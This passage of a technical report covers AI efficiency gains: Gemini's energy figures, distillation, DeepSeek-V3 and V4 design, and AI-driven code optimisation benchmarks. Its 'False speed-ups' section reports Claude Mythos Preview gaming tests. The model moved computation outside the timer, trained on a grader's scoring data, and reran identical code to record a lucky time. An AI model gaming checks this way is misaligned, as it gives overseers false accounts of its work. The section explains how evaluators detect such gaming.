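Idle machines now use about a tenth of the energy. If the factor of 1.4 came entirely from cutting idle time, their share would previously have been roughly a third, well within the 7–65% range in Lei and colleagues' replays of real requests.

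The factor of 23 is much harder to interpret, because it covers nearly everything else. Google lists many changes it expects contributed, but gives no separate factor for any of them.

| Change listed by Google | Kind of gain |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts designs | Algorithmic |
| Distillation into smaller models | Algorithmic, with larger batches as a side effect |
| Shorter number formats | Precision |
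| Speculative decoding | Utilisation |
| Larger batches | Utilisation |
| Better compilers and kernels | Utilisation |
| More efficient TPUs | Hardware |

Google says that the Transformer was 10–100 times more efficient than earlier designs, and that mixture-of-experts models can cut computation and data transfer by a similar factor. These figures compare whole families of designs, not Gemini in 2024 with Gemini in 2025. The Transformer dates from 2017, so its introduction can't explain any of the 23-fold gain.

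Google attributes the 33-fold fall to software efficiencies but also lists its own chips among the causes. If newer TPUs took over some of the prompts during the year, the 33-fold figure includes their energy savings, even though the breakdown has no separate factor for them.

The study shows that prompts took less machine time as well as less energy. Google spreads the emissions from manufacturing its machines over the hours they work, and these emissions fell 36-fold per median prompt, mainly because each prompt used fewer of those hours. One machine could therefore answer roughly 36 times as many median prompts as a year earlier. Machine time fell slightly more than energy, as you'd expect if busier machines draw more power.

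### How distillation produces both kinds of gain

In ordinary training, a language model learns from the one token that actually came next in the text. In distillation, the small model (the student) instead learns to match the probabilities that the larger one (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. With t(x) for the teacher's probability of token x and s(x) for the student's, training minimises

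**loss = −Σ t(x) log s(x)**

Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat". Ordinary training rewards the student only for predicting "mat". A teacher might assign probabilities of 40% to "mat", 25% to "sofa" and 20% to "floor", so the student learns from a single example that several endings are reasonable. Developers can also train the student on text the teacher writes, which doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities. Google uses distillation to make Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite from its larger models.

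A student model with a quarter of the parameters needs about a quarter of the operations per token. This is an algorithmic gain if the student performs as well as the model it replaces. Google points out that the student can also run in larger batches at the same latency.

For example, a model with 20 billion parameters at 16 bits has 40 GB of weights, which an H100 takes about 12 milliseconds to read. Suppose each request's KV cache adds 0.4 milliseconds, and users must get a token every 20 milliseconds. Its student model has 5 billion parameters and a KV cache a quarter of the size.

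| | Original model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights (ms) | 12 | 3 |
| Reading each request's cache (ms) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Largest batch within 20 ms | 20 | 170 |
| Tokens per second in total | 1,000 | 8,500 |

Both batches fit in the chip's 80 GB of memory. The student produces 8.5 times as many tokens per second. A factor of 4 comes from needing a quarter as many operations per token. The other factor of 2.1 is a utilisation gain, because the chip does 2.1 times as many useful operations per second. If the chip's power draw stayed the same, energy per token would also fall 8.5-fold. A split like Google's would probably count the whole saving as a model improvement, because all of it follows from changing the model.

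### What happened to prices at a fixed score

Google's study has no fixed standard of quality, so it can't show how much cheaper a given level of performance became. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated this from market prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token that any provider charged at the time, then fitted

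**log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t**

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of score / (1 − score), which spreads out scores close to 0 or 100%. For models with the same score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after hardware adjustment |
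|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – | – |

Prices for the same score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. Using only open-weight models removes much of the effect of falling profit margins, because any company can download and run them, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Dividing by the improvement in hardware then leaves a factor of about 3 a year.

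The hardware adjustment treats a 30% yearly improvement as a 30% fall in cost, which is a factor of 1.43. The cited source's title gives the improvement as 30% more performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Using that factor would leave about 3.5 instead of 3.2, a small difference compared with the intervals.

The choice of models matters more. Across all open-weight models with GPQA-Diamond scores, including poor-value ones, the price fell by a factor of only 1.2 per year before the hardware adjustment, and the interval is wide enough to include no fall. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers designed many of these models for other purposes, such as speed. The factor of 3 therefore applies to the best-value models rather than to typical ones.

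*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes much higher estimates from earlier work, in which prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. Those estimates used the price per token, which overstates the saving when newer models produce more tokens to solve the same problem.

#### Utilisation inside the remaining factor of 3

Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress in inference as a fall in the operations needed for a task, but they measure prices. With the identity from the start of this reference, the price of an answer is roughly

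**price ≈ margin × (cost per chip-second / P) × F / U**

where the margin is the price divided by the cost of the computing. Removing changes in the margin and in hardware cost leaves F / U, not F. A threefold fall could mean a third of the operations at the same utilisation, or two thirds of the operations at twice the utilisation. Continuous batching, better kernels and the other serving gains all lower the price in this way without lowering F. The team acknowledged this in an earlier post, *how fast is algorithmic progress in ai inference*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, which says that its estimates can include quantisation and better scheduling.

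That post also gives weak evidence of how large the utilisation part might be. It used prices that the team collected within about two months in 2025, so old and new models ran on similar chips and software, and their prices differed mainly because of the models themselves. The fall for open models was still 3- to 12-fold per year, which suggests that much of the gain came from the models. The evidence is weak because the post used a different benchmark and prices per token, and providers may not tune their software for old models.

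#### Is the rest mostly distillation?

Byrnes proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason for the threefold yearly fall. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then reach scores that used to require a bigger model.

A commenter objected that distillation should help only once. After developers adopt it, small models improve only as fast as large ones, so the gap between them stays the same. Byrnes replied that one developer might distil Claude Opus 3.5 into a 100-billion-parameter model, while another distils the better Opus 4.5 into a 40-billion-parameter model, and the two students might get the same scores. The cost of reaching that score would then keep falling for as long as the teachers improve. The commenter accepted this for students of a fixed size.

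Byrnes's reply shows that distillation could produce a continuing trend, but not that it produced most of this one. The price data are consistent with his view but don't confirm it. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may explain the difference.

If Byrnes is right, extra training compute offsets part of the saving on each answer. Besides training the teacher, developers often train small models on far more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute 10-fold in such ways takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. That is worthwhile for a model with hundreds of millions of users, but it wouldn't reduce total compute for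 one that few people use.

### Google's later figures

Google's 33-fold fall in energy per prompt is far above the market trend, and the company's later figures are much smaller. In the *Q4 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai, said the cost of serving a unit of Gemini's output fell by 78% over 2025, or 4.5-fold. He credited model optimisations, efficiency and better utilisation, but didn't say how much each contributed. About five months of this period overlap with the period covered by the energy study.

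In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that the cost of Search's main AI responses fell by more than 30% after they moved to the Gemini 3 models, this time crediting hardware as well as engineering. By July, the cost of responses in AI Mode, Search's chatbot, was at its lowest since launch, but Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives no number. These reports cover cost, not the energy of a median prompt, so they can't prove that progress slowed, but they make it risky to treat the 33-fold cut as a yearly rate.

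Google's environmental report for 2026 repeats the 33-fold figure, according to Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (2026). The company's total electricity use still rose 37% in 2025, after rising 27% in 2024, as it built more data centres for AI. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that the energy used per query could fall another 8- to 20-fold, but that includes gains from better hardware as well as from better models and serving software.

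## DeepSeek-V3, where the two kinds of gain mix

DeepSeek-V3 is an open language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model and its training, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the hardware shaped the design. DeepSeek's engineers chose the model and the software together. Some of their changes reduced the number of operations but made the chips harder to keep busy, and other changes made up for that. Four of these changes matter most for the identity time = F / (N × P × U).

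### Mixture of experts: fewer operations, more communication

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, the feed-forward network consists of 256 small "routed" experts and one shared expert that every token uses. A router scores each routed expert by comparing the token's vector u with a learned vector e for that expert:

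**score = sigmoid(u · e)**

The token goes to the eight experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

This lowers F, and Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at about 250 GFLOP per token, compared with 394 for a dense 72-billion-parameter model and 2,448 for Llama 3.1 405B. The tenfold difference from Llama isn't all due to MoE, because the training text and much else differ too. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes puts the gain from MoE at a factor of 2, or perhaps 3 for DeepSeek's highly optimised version.

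MoE can also lower U when some experts get more tokens than others. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relies mostly on a bias added to each expert's score. After each step, the program lowers the bias by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by 0.001 for underloaded ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

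The other threat to utilisation is communication. DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so much of the traffic to and from them crosses between servers. Links inside a server carry about 160 GB per second, while each GPU's link to other servers carries only 50. DeepSeek therefore limited the router to choosing experts on at most four servers for each token. The token crosses the slower network once per server, and the faster links then pass it to the right GPUs. This rule restricts the model itself to raise utilisation.

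### Multi-head latent attention: a smaller cache

V3's attention mechanism mainly helps with serving, where the KV cache limits the batch size. Earlier designs shrank the cache by making attention heads share keys and values, either across all heads (multi-query attention) or within groups of heads (grouped-query attention). *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that both perform worse than ordinary multi-head attention.

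Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with its previous model, V2, compresses the keys and values instead. For each token, it multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a short vector c of 512 numbers. Each head can recover its own key and value from c with further learned matrices. The cache holds only c and a 64-number key that encodes the token's position, so at 16 bits it takes up

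**(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token**

The last row of the table is calculated from V3's 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and value. The other rows are from Zhao and colleagues.

| Model | Attention | Cache per token (KB) | Relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 70 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 328 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 516 | 7.3 |
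| V3 with ordinary attention | Multi-head | 3,998 | 57 |

MLA also raises the arithmetic intensity of decoding. If M is the matrix that turns c into a head's key, the score for a query q is q · (Mc), which equals (Mᵀq) · c. An engine can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored c. All 128 heads then use the same 576 numbers for each cached token. For each of these tokens, a layer does about 279,000 operations and reads 1,152 bytes, so the intensity is about 240 FLOP per byte, compared with about 1 for ordinary attention.

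This shortcut takes about 3.4 times as many attention operations as ordinary attention, so F rises while U rises much more. MLA fails the test of mathematical equivalence because developers have to train the model with it, but DeepSeek reports performance comparable to ordinary attention. Byrnes puts MLA in a separate category of innovations that make long contexts practical. He thinks they are very important but doesn't know how to quantify them.

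### Training with 8-bit numbers

Training with 8-bit numbers raises P. The H800's 16-bit peak is 989 TFLOP/s, the same as the H100's, and its 8-bit peak is twice that. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most matrix multiplications and kept attention, normalisation, the router and the model's first and last steps at higher precision. The chips already supported 8-bit arithmetic, so the gain needed no new hardware.

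One obstacle was the narrow range of 8-bit numbers. Software normally scales a whole matrix to fit this range, but a single very large value can then push many small ones to zero. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 activations (intermediate results) and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale.

The other obstacle was that the H800 chip keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up 8-bit products. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. V3's kernels therefore move the partial sum to the chip's general arithmetic units after every 128 terms and continue adding there with 32 bits. This lowers utilisation somewhat, though one group of threads can keep multiplying while another moves its sums. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips support scaling in small groups directly.

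To check whether coarser rounding would raise F, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, each once with 8-bit and once with 16-bit numbers, on about a trillion tokens per run. The losses differed by less than 0.25%, within the normal randomness of training. A full-scale comparison would have been too expensive. Shorter numbers also halved the data that GPUs send to the experts, which helps raise U.

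### DualPipe: computing while data travels

With V3's experts spread over eight servers, communication would take about as much time as computation. If the chips alternated between the two, they would sit idle about half the time. DualPipe, DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so the chips compute for one while the other's data is travelling. Micro-batches enter the pipeline from both ends, so the chips must hold two copies of the parameters.

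DualPipe also shortens the pipeline bubble, measured here as a time instead of a share. Let k be the number of stages, f the time for a forward pass through one stage, b the time for a full backward pass, w the part of b that computes gradients for the weights, and p the time for an overlapped pair of passes.

| Schedule | Bubble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (k − 1)(f + b) | 45 |
| Postponing the weight gradients | (k − 1)(f + b − 2w) | 15 |
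| DualPipe | (k/2 − 1)(p + b − 3w) | 14 |

The example uses V3's 16 stages with f = 1, b = 2, w = 1 and p = 3, so it assumes there is no communication to hide. In that case, DualPipe barely improves on the second schedule, and its main advantage is the overlap. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step at 19.9 seconds, of which the bubble took up 2.1 seconds, or about 10%.

The overlap isn't free either. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, which leaves 85% for computing.

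DualPipe raises U, but how much it gains depends on the baseline. Removing the overlap from V3 could nearly double the training time. If the baseline is instead a dense model with little communication to hide, DualPipe mostly restores utilisation that MoE would otherwise have lost. Multiplying a factor of 2 for DualPipe by MoE's full saving in operations would therefore overstate the total gain.

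### How well the run used its chips

Utilisation can be estimated from the published totals. Pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours on 14.8 trillion tokens:

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

**3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 TFLOP/s per chip**

That is 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. The estimate leaves out comparing queries with keys and averaging values, because these operations don't involve parameters. Zhao and colleagues give two figures that include them. For the lower one, they count only the half of the score matrix that the model needs, since each token attends only to earlier ones. For the higher one, they count the whole matrix.

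| Operations counted | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter per token | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| With the needed half of attention | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| With the whole score matrix | 432 | 44% | 22% |

All three rows describe the same speed, about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. Neither the 8-bit nor the 16-bit peak is quite the right one to compare against, because the run mixed precisions. If the parameter operations ran at 8 bits and the needed attention operations at 16, utilisation would be about 22%. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give an operation rate over six times the 16-bit peak, which is impossible.

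The estimate also leaves out the small layer for multi-token prediction and any time lost to failures that isn't in the published hours. Those hours are exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 that DeepSeek reports per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have calculated the total from the steady training speed rather than taken it from a log of the whole run. The widely quoted cost of $5.576 million assumes $2 per GPU-hour. It includes another 124,000 GPU-hours for extending the context length and post-training, but not earlier research and experiments.

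Llama 3.1 405B reached 400 TFLOP/s per chip, slightly more than V3's 385, on a larger cluster using 16-bit numbers. V3's 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling therefore only roughly made up for its heavier communication and slower links. But Llama 3.1 needed 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (F), over ten times as many as V3. DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed the other open models of its time, so most of its low training cost came from needing fewer operations. Without the work on utilisation, though, much of that saving could have been lost to idle chip time.

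### One day of serving in 2025

In March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for the service that ran V3 and its reasoning model, R1. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time, the service processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which relays the figures. A server with eight H800s averaged 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode.

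Of the tokens counted in the input figure, 56.3% had keys and values already stored on disk from earlier requests. The servers skipped most of the work for those tokens, so each server processed about 32,000 new tokens per second. Like the shared prompts in vLLM, these cache hits lower F.

Users received 20–22 tokens per second on average, which implies that each GPU was handling about 88 requests at once. At an average of 4,989 tokens per request, their caches would take up about 31 GB at 16 bits, which fits on an 80 GB chip alongside its share of the weights. If the cache used as much memory per token as Llama 3.1's, they would take up 227 GB. Assuming two operations per active parameter for each output token, each GPU performed about 137 TFLOP/s, or 14% of its 16-bit peak, excluding attention. That is high for decoding, where a chip serving a single request can run below 1% of its peak.

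The throughput depends heavily on that modest speed per user. In SemiAnalysis's *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, an H100 sustained 74 tokens per second when each user got 50 per second, compared with a peak of 1,376 across all settings. Zhao and colleagues calculate that even with perfect overlap, communication over the H800's network would limit each user to about 67 tokens per second. In their example, each GPU takes 121 microseconds to send 32 tokens to nine experts and collect the results. Doing this for two alternating micro-batches in each of 61 layers takes 14.8 milliseconds per output token.

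LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an independent attempt to match DeepSeek's system on 96 H100s. The attempt reached 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per server with 2,000-token prompts. These rates are higher than DeepSeek's, but they come from a benchmark, while DeepSeek's are averages over real requests of varying lengths.

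DeepSeek also stated a theoretical profit margin of 545%. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that this figure compares $87,072 a day for renting GPUs at $2 per hour with the $562,027 DeepSeek would have earned by charging R1's prices for every token. The percentage is relative to cost, so the margin on revenue would be 85%. Actual revenue was lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and prices fell at night. The cost covers only GPU rental, not training or staff. The figure shows that serving was cheap relative to R1's list prices, but not that DeepSeek as a company was profitable.

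### Did a shortage of chips push this work?

DeepSeek's account attributes several design choices to hardware restrictions. To comply with export rules, Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between GPUs within a server from 900 GB per second on the H100 to 400 on the H800, counting both directions. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism in training because of the slower links, and they designed the four-server routing rule around the remaining speed gap between links within a server and links between servers. Their network could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but they installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

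Restricted chips have also changed how others tune their software. The H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, has more memory bandwidth than the H800 but much less computing power. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes a setup for DeepSeek-R1 that keeps prefill within single H20 servers, because spreading it over several could delay the first token too much.

The case that restrictions prompted the work is weaker for MoE, MLA and 8-bit training. All three would save money on unrestricted chips too, and companies with far more hardware have adopted two of them. Google lists MoE among Gemini's efficiency gains, and Meta trained Llama 4 with 8-bit numbers. A developer with a small budget has much the same incentive to save compute as one with few chips, and Zhao and colleagues present their work as a way for smaller teams to compete. Restrictions probably explain much of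 the work on communication, but no one can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s.

### What DeepSeek changed in V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two successors, one larger than V3 and one smaller, that can handle a million tokens of context. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of 284 billion. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about three times as many operations as training V3. With V4-Pro, DeepSeek used its efficiency gains to train a bigger model rather than to reduce training compute.

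MLA shortened the cache entry for each token, while V4 also reduces the number of entries. According to LMSYS (2026), some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry, and each new token attends to only 512 of these. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all of them. Both kinds of layer keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. For a million tokens, the first kind stores about 250,000 compressed entries and the second about 7,800.

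| At a context of a million tokens | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per new token, relative to V3.2 | 27% | 10% |
| KV cache, relative to V3.2 | 10% | 7% |

These are DeepSeek's estimates for the longest context, where attention accounts for most of the computation. On short texts, V4-Pro may need more operations per token than V3 because it has more active parameters. DeepSeek also converts all operations to 8-bit equivalents, so the first row probably includes some gain from lower precision.

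V4 stores its routed experts' weights as 4-bit numbers. On current chips, multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number has the same peak speed as multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so P doesn't change. DeepSeek says future hardware could make the 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficient. For now, the benefit is that the smaller weights take up less memory and are faster to read.

A new kernel for the MoE layers combines communication and computation. It divides the experts into small groups and starts computing for one group as soon as its tokens arrive, while the next group's tokens are still in transit. DeepSeek reports that this makes general inference 1.50–1.73 times faster than strong baselines that don't combine the two, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Communication can stay hidden as long as a chip does no more than 6,144 operations in the time its links take to move one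 byte. This threshold is a balance point for the network, much like the roofline's for memory. Because the kernel keeps arithmetic units, memory and network busy at once, the chip's power limit becomes a bottleneck instead.

V4 also drops the limit on how many servers a token's experts can be on. DeepSeek redesigned how it splits the model across chips to keep training efficient without that limit, so better software removed a restriction that the network between servers had imposed on V3's design.

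Later work has continued to pursue both kinds of gain. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which compresses the cache further, most layers need only 15 kernels in prefill and 11 in decode. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) reports tests of a 4-bit cache on DeepSeek-R1. Simply rounding the cache to 4 bits lowered the average score on nine benchmarks from 59.8 to 54.1, while a more careful method kept it at 59.8.

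## What AI systems add by optimising code

AI systems now do some of the work of making software faster. Kernels suit them well because a computer can check a new kernel automatically, usually within minutes, by running it on test inputs and comparing its output and speed with the old kernel's. An AI system can therefore try many versions and keep the fastest correct one. A new learning method is harder to test because someone has to train a model with it. METR points out that the effect of a change to a frontier model's training may become clear only after millions of dollars of computing, though small runs can give a rough idea.

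### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, improves programs through repeated rounds of changes and selection. An engineer gives it a working program, instructions and an evaluator, which is code that scores new versions. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs so far into a prompt, and Gemini models propose changes to them. The evaluator then runs and scores each new version. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only the best correct programs join the database for the next round, and the selection also preserves some variety among them.

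Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made an important matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster by finding better ways to divide the matrices into blocks. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time:

**f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so f ≈ 0.053**

Even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%. A 1% saving is still worth having on a large run, since it frees all the chips for almost a day every three months.

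AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the overall effect, which would depend on text length. If attention takes 7% of a training step, as the FlashAttention-2 tests implied for short texts, the step becomes 1.7% shorter. If it takes 45%, as they implied for longer texts, the step becomes 11% shorter.

The other large result came from scheduling. Some machines in a data centre run out of memory while their processors still have capacity, which VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls "stranded resources". AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for placing jobs that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Unlike the 23%, this figure covers the whole fleet, so in a fleet of a million identical machines the gain would equal the capacity of 7,000 machines.

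All three are utilisation gains. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices using 48 multiplications instead of the 49 that Strassen's algorithm needs. But the method uses complex numbers. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, points out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the method would need between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers. Neural networks mostly use ordinary numbers, so the method is unlikely to reduce the computation they need.

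Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. Davis notes that Google DeepMind hadn't published how much human time, how many attempts or how much computing each result took.

### Kernels that engineers had already tuned

Later systems also gain less against better baselines. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write 16-bit matrix multiplication kernels for the A100. Across 1,000 configurations, its kernels were 22.0% faster than PyTorch's standard function, but only 11.4% faster than an Nvidia library that searches for the best kernel for each case. If matrix multiplication took 70% of a training step and all of it ran 11.4% faster, the step would be about 7% shorter.

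*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports cutting the running time of matrix multiplication on Huawei's Ascend chips by 6.55%. This gain came from a solver that only chose how to divide the matrices. The team also built an agent that rewrites the kernels.

Potential gains are larger where nobody has yet written a fused kernel. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that combined matrix multiplication and normalisation in one kernel, with speed-ups of 1.2 to 2.0 times in most tested cases and no slowdowns. Engineers might have thought of the fusion themselves, but finding block sizes that work for every input takes a lot of trial and error. The agent cut development from weeks to hours, which could matter more than the speed-up when a company has to support many kernels and several kinds of chip.

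### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small language model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

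The table combines results from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* and its report on Claude Mythos Preview. It also includes a separate kernel task from the same reports.

| Model | Training code, average speed-up | Kernel task (hard version), best speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 109 |
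| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 | 190 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 52 | 399 |

On the kernel task, Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with about 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours. The speed-up also depends on the tools around the model. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental setup, more than twice what it achieved with the standard one.

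The training code runs only on a CPU, so the task doesn't test how well a model can keep thousands of accelerators busy. Anthropic's reports describe the starting code only as a small training implementation, but the results suggest it was very inefficient. If the factor of 52 came entirely from better utilisation, the original code must have run at less than 2% of the CPU's peak.

Tuned production code can't improve that much, because a run that already reaches 40% of peak can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from utilisation. Anthropic warns that the task's figure isn't a real-world training speed-up and depends heavily on the starting code. It considers the comparison between models more informative, and that comparison shows very fast progress. The human figure is less useful for comparison because it gives the time needed to reach a speed-up of 4, not the most an expert could achieve.

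### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is a harder test because people had already optimised its code for almost two years. METR examined the four records out of 77 that credit an AI agent alongside a human. One introduced the fused loss kernel described earlier, and another improved how a kernel accesses memory. The third changed how the GPUs share work and how the model combines its layers, and the fourth adjusted the learning rate and started training on shorter texts. The agent behind the fourth also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug humans had missed for months.

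METR rates all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and none as original. But many recent human records look similar, so four cases are weak evidence about whether agents have shallower ideas than people. We also don't know how much the humans guided the agents or how many failed attempts went unreported.

In July 2026, METR published a more controlled test. The test introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR used its estimate that human experts cost $2,500 per 1% speed-up. It then had each agent start from record 78 with up to $10,000 for AI use and computing.

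The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, while $10,000 of human labour should make it about 4% faster. Agents tend to find improvements early and then run out of ideas. METR's setup was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. However, METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the final speed-up much.

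The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. The test also leaves out humans and agents working together, which might achieve more than either alone.

METR asked the contest's maintainer which of the agents' changes he would accept. The table gives a selection, with the gains estimated before METR's final checks.

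| Agent | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter training schedule, with a larger share for long texts | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Attention to fewer earlier tokens in the last stage | 0.6% | Acceptable, less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of training text | 0.4% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's weights over recent steps | 0.5% | Good |
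| GPT-5.5 | Skipping updates to large layers just before the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |

The maintainer would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves useful gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a similar result on another track of the contest. Contestants on this track can change only the optimiser and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps, so better utilisation doesn't improve the score. Two agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 H200 hours. They reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990, by tuning and combining methods that people had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be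 new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

### False speed-ups

An automated optimiser can also exploit flaws in the test. In Anthropic's training task, Claude Mythos Preview moved the calculation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the timer measured only a lookup of the finished result. In a forecasting task, the model found the grader's scoring data and trained on it. Anthropic checks the records of all attempts for such problems. It excluded the invalid attempts from the scores and had people review every top-scoring attempt.

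Noise can produce false gains even when the test is sound. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished optimising, most of them with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. The code typically took about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded 7.473 as a new best, a false gain of 1.4%. This is about as large as the best agent's real gain in METR's test. If timings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1%, the fastest of 160 identical runs will on average be about 2.7% faster than the mean.

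METR reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times, which eliminated the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. Prime Intellect required results to clear a statistical threshold and removed components one at a time to see which ones helped. In its last round, removing harmful components and retuning some settings saved about 20 more steps. Testing many input sizes, as *CUDA-L2* and *KernelEvolve* did, helps catch kernels that are fast only in one case.

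Repeated timing doesn't catch every problem. One of Opus 4.8's changes made training continue past the planned end and stop as soon as the loss first reached the target. This meets the target faster, but the maintainer rejected the change because it was too closely fitted to this one test.

### Better utilisation or new learning methods?

The gains that companies have publicly reported from production systems are mostly in utilisation. Google's and Meta's examples all make existing calculations run faster or keep machines busier. Google reports overall effects of around 1%, while Meta's larger gains apply to individual kernels.

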